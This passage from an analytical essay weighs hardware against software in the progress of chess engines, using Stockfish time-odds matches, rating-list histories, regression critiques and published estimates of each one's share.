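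Stockfish 1.0 ran on a desktop at 1.8 million nodes a second, with 90 minutes plus 60 seconds a move. Stockfish 17.1 had 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, equivalent to about 50 nodes a second at the longer time control, and scored 36 out of 100. It usually reached good positions but blundered to tactics two to four moves deep. With twice the time, it scored 59.5. The doubling added about 170 Elo, which supports the steep lower end of Hippke's curve using games between two different versions, rather than between an engine and a slower copy of itself.

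In a 60-move game, the break-even point would be around 12,000 nodes a move against 270 million, a ratio of more than 20,000. This ratio is higher than Kominek's last figure, as expected, because version 1.0 is older and weaker than 1.9.1.

EvilNalu guessed that a 386 could run Stockfish 17.1 at 350 nodes a second and still play at a rating above 3,000, ignoring memory limits. He assumed that Stockfish 17.1 would run at 35% of Stockfish 6's speed, as it does on his modern machines. But a 386 has no SIMD instructions for the neural network, so the real speed would be much lower.

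The other recent examples are less informative. *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1* (Omnius8472, 2025) reports a single game, in which the new engine had only a minute and won with milliseconds left. *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (2026) describes Houdini losing to Stockfish 18 despite having 100 times as much time.

Stockfish does not win under every handicap. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, Larry Kaufman (2020) doubted Milos Stanisavljevic's claim that Stockfish with NNUE could play at 2,400 Elo when it looked only one ply ahead. The contributor mwyoung then matched Stockfish, limited to one ply, against Mephisto Gideon, a 1993 program that searched 15 million nodes per move on a modern PC. Gideon won all eight games. Stockfish used about 4,000 nodes per move, not much less than in EvilNalu's tests, so the one-ply limit probably hurt it more than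 the number of nodes did, because even an excellent evaluation cannot replace looking at the opponent's reply.

### Memory and the smallest machines

These matches give the new program little time but usually plenty of memory. When syzygy cited Zhukov's result as proof of massive software progress, Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since the 8-bit era, replied that much of that progress was possible only because of large memories and high speeds. Stockfish keeps big tables of which moves have worked well in the current search, and learns a lot about a position in the first few milliseconds. He argued that nobody did this earlier because it was physically impossible. He expected Stockfish to win even with only 64 kilobytes for its tables, but by a smaller margin.

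syzygy answered that his own computer had two gigabytes of memory in 2005, and that a quarter of that would have been more than enough for Stockfish in such fast games. In Zhukov's match, Stockfish's hash table was just 8 megabytes and Fruit's was 256. For a comparison with 2005, syzygy is clearly right. Whittington's objection matters more for comparisons with the 1980s, although memory may be less of an obstacle than he thought. Folkert van Heusden replied that he had fitted an NNUE network into 320 kilobytes.

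Hippke thought memory made a difference of only a few Elo for Stockfish, but the Stockfish project's tests of small hash tables suggest that the effect is larger on an old machine. Hippke also gave modest estimates for the other factors Christiano had wanted to control. Endgame tables for up to seven pieces, which take up 140 terabytes, add about 50 Elo, and opening books add little. Thinking during the opponent's turn is worth about as much as 30% more time.

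On the smallest machines, software progress may have added much less. Thorsten Czub challenged today's programmers to beat the Mephisto Nigel Short, a dedicated chess computer of the early 1990s with a 5 MHz processor, 64 kilobytes of program storage and 8 kilobytes of working memory. The Swedish list rates it at 1,950. Another contributor to *The future of computer chess* expected little progress on such a machine because, as Dailey had argued, modern search techniques need depth, and it searches only 500 to 600 nodes a second. Blass guessed that modern knowledge would add at least 200 Elo, but said someone would have to pay a programmer to find out.

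### Playing at the level of 1995 or of 2015

Christiano drew his own conclusions from Hippke's later graphs, which compared Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, with Stockfish 8. He chose Stockfish 8 over a neural version to exclude the computing used for training.

Christiano wrote in December 2021 that a team with modern software could have won the 1995 championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing power. A team with the old software and modern hardware could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on computing. These gains equal between five and six doublings for software and well over ten for hardware, so software's share is at most about 36%. Christiano called software several times less important by this measure, even though investment in it had grown much faster.

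He found software far more important for play at the level of 2015, which he thought the old programs could not reach. He considered the factor of 50 more relevant to his own question, which was how much a project would gain from having 20 years of software progress before anyone else. He added that the saving would have been much larger relative to Deep Blue, which used far more computing power than Fritz.

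Christiano's two conclusions, a factor of 50 at 1995 budgets and more than 1,000 at 2020 budgets, fit the matches. Kominek found the same kind of increase within a single pair of programs. Kominek's figures also show how quickly an old program becomes unable to keep up. Stockfish 1.9.1 already needs 256 million nodes to match Stockfish 17.1 at 33,000, and a modern processor core searches 33,000 nodes in a small fraction of a second.

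## Estimates from the historical record

Each of these matches compares two programs, but rating lists follow the leading programs over decades. The Swedish list, which *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses as its baseline, begins in 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation, a dedicated chess computer rated 1,631. In May 2022, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022), Leela Chess Zero led with 3,591. That is a rise of 1,960 points in 38 years, or about 52 a year.

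Leela reached its rating with a graphics card, which Stockfish 13, rated 15 points lower, could not use. Every rating on such a list describes a program and a computer together, so the list gives A and D in the four-rating table but not B or C. To divide the gain between hardware and algorithms, researchers must either use separate measurements of the effect of faster hardware or look for a statistical relationship between ratings and machine speeds.

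### Software as the remainder

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's contribution from the total progress in each field and attributed the rest to software. Chess engines gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades. Grace found the estimates of hardware's contribution "very noisy" but consistent with about half of that gain.

The plausible range for hardware's share of the gains is wide. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and the best programs gain 100 Elo in that time. If a doubling adds 30 Elo, hardware's share is 30%, and if it adds 60, the share is 60%. Grace's evidence doesn't rule out either value.

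Part of that evidence comes from 2008, when the Swedish testers moved to a computer with twice the clock speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Grace used another list's ratings of the engine Rybka to estimate that each doubling of the cores added 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30. That left 0 to 30 points for the doubling of clock speed, compared with the usual estimate of 60 on chess forums.

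The top rating on the Swedish list jumped when the new computer arrived, but Deep Rybka 3 took first place at the same time, so the list alone could not show which caused the jump. Two other lists, which had not changed their hardware, also showed a large jump, so part of the gain came from Rybka. The Swedish jump was larger by roughly 120 points, the amount the average program had gained from the new computer. We can separate the two effects here only because the other testers had kept the same hardware.

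The methods behind rating lists also change. At the start of 2012, all the top engines on one list lost about 200 points at once, equal to four years of progress at 50 Elo a year. Grace took the drop as a sign that the testers had adjusted their calculations.

Subtracting the hardware gain from the total also counts the whole interaction between hardware and software as software if we measure the hardware gain on the old program, and as hardware if we measure it on the new one. Grace's hardware figures came from both Belle in the 1970s and Rybka thirty years later, so the estimate of "about half" is not based consistently on either method.

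### Two trends that rise together

Thompson and colleagues used the statistical approach. They collected ratings and computing power for programs from Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019, taking the ratings from matches against humans until 2006 and from the computer world championship after that. For the 31 programs in their main analysis, the line that fits best is

Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(computing power),

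so ten times as much computing power goes with 242 more Elo. The line accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings, a statistic called R². Thompson and colleagues conclude that other factors, such as algorithms that improved independently of computing power, explain only the remaining 12%.

In a regression of Elo ratings on computing power, R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, not how much of the rise in ratings computing power caused. Suppose computing power grows tenfold every seven years, each tenfold increase adds 120 Elo, and programmers add another 17 Elo a year on any machine. Over seven years, ratings rise by 120 + 119 = 239 Elo while computing power rises tenfold. A regression that includes only computing power will find 239 Elo per tenfold increase, about twice the true effect, with an R² of 100%.

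A regression on the calendar year alone, as a stand-in for software, would also have an R² of 100%. Its slope would be 34 Elo a year, again twice the true effect. Each regression attributes the entire gain to the one input it includes. In general, if hardware h and software s have effects a and b, and s rises in proportion to h (s = ch), a regression on h alone has a slope of a + bc.

David Levy and Monroe Newborn's 1991 argument about search depth has the same weakness. They pointed out that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs had gained about 200 Elo for each extra ply that faster hardware allowed, which agreed with Ken Thompson's results for Belle. Grace objected that this would mean almost no software progress in eleven years, which seemed implausible.

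Putting both inputs into the equation solves the problem only if they sometimes move separately. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for how much information is lost when they move together. If two inputs have a correlation of ρ, then n observations are about as informative about their separate effects as n(1 − ρ²) observations of uncorrelated inputs. In the paper's data on American productivity and research, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three years with uncorrelated inputs.

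Hardware and software gains are nearly as hard to separate in chess. In a separate regression by Thompson and colleagues, the calendar year accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power. If the year stands in for software, the 31 programs give about as much information about the effect of hardware alone as roughly four programs (31 × 0.12) would if computing power were unrelated to year.

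To check whether the shared trend had misled them, Thompson and colleagues also compared changes instead of levels, testing whether ratings rose by more than usual when computing power did. The estimate fell from 242 Elo per tenfold increase in computing power to 93, with a standard error of 55, and R² fell from 88% to 3%. The 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate runs from about −15 to 201, so it includes zero and excludes 242.

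They note that this is a stricter test, because it requires ratings to respond immediately to new hardware, which programmers may need time to exploit. The test is also noisy, with a typical error of 1,767 Elo compared with 180 in the main analysis, so 93 is not a better estimate than 242. But the sharp drop in R² suggests that the close fit came mostly from the shared trend.

### Positions per second

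The measure of computing power is also a problem. Thompson and colleagues count arithmetic operations for Go and weather forecasting, but for chess they count positions searched per second, which software can change. The MMX patch for NNUE doubled Stockfish's speed on a Pentium III. A doubling corresponds to 73 Elo on the fitted line, so the regression would count the patch as 73 Elo of better hardware. It would count a slower but more accurate evaluation as a weaker computer.

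AlphaZero is the extreme case. It beat Stockfish in their 2017 match while searching 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The fitted line would put AlphaZero about 710 Elo behind Stockfish.

Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second in 1997, over three times as many as Stockfish 8 did in the 2018 match. The line relating search speed to Elo would therefore make Deep Blue about 130 Elo stronger. But by the ratings Hippke used, Stockfish 8 was roughly 450 points above Kasparov's level. Since Stockfish 8 searched fewer positions per second, its greater strength must have come from something else.

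The average growth rates also imply that software contributed very little. Ratings in the data rose by 37.6 Elo a year and computing power by 38% a year, or 0.14 on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying 0.14 by 242 gives 34 Elo a year from computing power, which leaves less than 4 for everything else. In matches on equal hardware, however, Crafty gained 24 Elo a year between 1995 and 2010, and Stockfish gained 47 a year between 2013 and 2021 by the lower of its two ratings. Those matches don't cover the decades before 1995, when software may have improved more slowly.

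### The case for a causal reading

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that trends over time would not normally justify a causal claim, so they rely instead on experiments by engineers. Weather forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. They also argue that organisations would not have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for more powerful systems if the extra power had brought no benefit.

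They admit that the argument from experiments may be weaker for chess after 1997. The cost of the computers used for chess peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, so programmers may have had less reason to check that each increase was worthwhile.

Experiments with a single program support the fitted slope of 73 Elo per doubling better than the spending does. Hyatt measured similar values, 76 and 88 Elo, when he halved Crafty's time. Before the Kasparov match, the Deep Blue team expected 200 Elo from a tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 that the slope implies. For engines of the 1990s, 242 Elo per tenfold increase may be a reasonable estimate of what hardware added. That estimate does not fit a modern engine, whose gain per doubling ranges from 17 to 268 Elo on Hippke's curve.

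Even a correct slope would not show that hardware alone deserves 88% of the credit. Thompson and colleagues say their figure for computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to harness it, so it counts Christiano's third factor, software adapted to bigger computers, as hardware. Hyatt would have agreed with this choice, but Dailey would not have.

Erdil and Besiroglu report that Tom Adamczewski's 2022 study, *The relative importance of hardware and software progress: evidence from computer chess*, held clock speed fixed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software. That would give hardware about two-thirds of the gain. Later in their paper, summarising chess together with other fields, they say that hardware generally accounts for "slightly more" than software, which suggests a share closer to half. They do not give the period or the unit of measurement for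 the chess estimate. Clock speed is also an incomplete measure of hardware, because newer processors do more work per cycle and have more cores.

### Turning Elo into computing power

Some researchers need to express software progress as a multiple of computation. Erdil and colleagues did this for Stockfish between 2013 and 2024, to study how research effort affects progress. They started from Elo gains in the project's own tests and converted each gain ΔE with the formula

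efficiency factor = exp(ΔE / 143).

Under the formula, a doubling of computation corresponds to 143 × ln 2, or 99 Elo, for every version of the engine and every computing budget. A gain can be cleanly divided between hardware and software only if it is equivalent to the same multiple of computation at every budget. The formula assumes this condition holds, so the results cannot be evidence for it.

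The constant matches the Stockfish project's measurements of small speedups. At a time control of 60+0.6 seconds, making the engine 1% faster adds 1.43 Elo. A 1% speedup raises the natural logarithm of speed by about 0.01, so the constant is 143 Elo per unit of the logarithm. At 10+0.1, the same speedup adds 2.10 Elo, which gives a constant of 210, or 146 Elo per doubling of speed. A 100-Elo improvement is therefore equivalent to making the engine 2.0 times as fast at the longer time control and 1.6 times as fast at the shorter one.

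Both factors are extrapolations. The largest speedup in the data is 16%, and the project recommends its simple rule only for speedups below about 5%. The project has also measured larger differences directly, by giving Stockfish 14 extra time against Stockfish 17:

| Time control for Stockfish 17 | Its lead with equal time | Extra time Stockfish 14 needs to draw level | Factor from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
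| 10+0.1 | 165 Elo | about 6 times | 3.2 |
| 60+0.6 | 164 Elo | about 16 times | 3.1 |

The factor of 16 is an extrapolation, because Stockfish 14 was still 46 Elo behind with eight times as much time. Even so, the compute-equivalent gain clearly grows with the budget while the lead in Elo stays the same. The formula gives nearly the same factor in both rows, and it is too low in both.

The formula for converting Elo gaps into time factors can give results that are too high or too low, depending on which ratings are used. Hippke found that Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much time to match Stockfish 13. The formula gives a factor of 82 from the 631-Elo gap in the Stockfish project's own tests and 14 from the 379-Elo gap on the independent rating list.

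Erdil and colleagues report that Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year. The 55% appears to be a continuous rate, equivalent to about 73% with annual compounding, because a gain of 631 Elo over eight years implies the same pace. They also estimate that each 1% of growth in research effort eventually comes with 0.83% growth in efficiency. This figure, called the returns to research, is close to 1, the value above which progress could keep accelerating in models where it feeds back into research.

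This estimate is inversely proportional to the constant. With 210 instead of 143, it would be 0.56. When Stockfish 14 had four times as much time at 60+0.6, it gained only about 38 Elo per doubling, and a constant based on that figure would raise the estimate to about 2.2. The result can therefore be above or below 1, depending on the conversion used. Erdil and colleagues warn that software may save more computation in large applications than in small ones, and that a single efficiency figure is an approximation.

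### The published splits

For years there were few figures to compare. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, had no real data on the split until coming across Hyatt's 2010 post. *Software vs hardware* (Uski, 2022) quotes a later estimate by the Stockfish developer VandeVondele that a top 2010 processor running 2010 Stockfish would need over 4,000 times as long to match the analysis of a top 2022 processor running 2022 Stockfish. By a general benchmark, the processors accounted for a factor of about 10, which leaves about 400 for software.

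Where an estimate gives two factors, the table counts doublings to calculate hardware's share.

| Estimate | Period | Hardware | Unit | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | four decades to 2013 | various | Elo | about 50% |
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | positions per second, up 38% a year | variation in Elo | 88% |
| Adamczewski | not reported | clock speed fixed | not reported | about 67% |
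| Hyatt | 1995–2010 | Pentium to six-core i7, 1,024 times faster | Elo | about 69% |
| Christiano | 1995 to the 2020s | over 1,000 times less spending for 1995-level play | doublings | at least 64% |
| Laskos | 2002–2011 | typical PCs | Elo | 37–39% |
| Hippke, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* | 2013–2021 | desktop processors, 8 times faster | Elo; doublings | 30–50% as published, 23–33% when corrected; 38% |
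| VandeVondele | 2010–2022 | top processors, 10 times faster | doublings | about 28% |
| syzygy, *The future of computer chess* | 2005–2020 | one core, less than 10 times faster | doublings | under 25% |

Several of these figures differ because they measure different things. Hippke's 38% and VandeVondele's 28% correspond to similar rates of software progress, worth a doubling of computation every 19 months in Hippke's matches and every 17 months in VandeVondele's estimate. Most of the gap between their software factors, 32 and 400, comes from the longer period VandeVondele's estimate covers.

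Christiano and syzygy also considered different levels of play, so their estimates can both be right. Christiano's factor of 50 for software applies to winning the 1995 championship, while syzygy's factor of over 1,000 comes from a match in which the old program searched 275 million positions per move. The estimates cover different periods too, and syzygy counted only one core, which leaves out most of the recent growth in processors.

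Hyatt and Laskos disagree more directly, since they both used Elo and their periods overlap. Hyatt estimated that hardware added 53 Elo a year, and Laskos estimated about 35. Most of this difference depends on how much Elo each doubling adds, which testers can measure. Hyatt assumed 80, and at 60 his estimate would drop to 40 Elo a year. Their software estimates, 24 Elo a year for Hyatt and 55 to 60 for Laskos, differ mainly because Hyatt followed one program and Laskos followed the best available.

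Grace's estimates and those of Thompson and colleagues both cover many decades, and they differ less on hardware than their percentages suggest. Grace attributes half of a gain of 50 Elo a year to hardware, or 25 Elo, while Thompson and colleagues attribute 34 Elo a year to it in their regression. For software, the figures are 25 and less than 4 Elo a year. Part of the software gap arises because Thompson and colleagues count adaptation to new hardware as computing power. The rest is a disagreement about how much programs improved on a fixed machine, and for the years since 1995, matches on equal hardware support Grace's estimate.

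Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In the 2025 thread, Thorsten Czub asked whether the use of GPUs should count as a jump in software or in hardware. Leela's lead on the Swedish list in 2022 could be counted as either.
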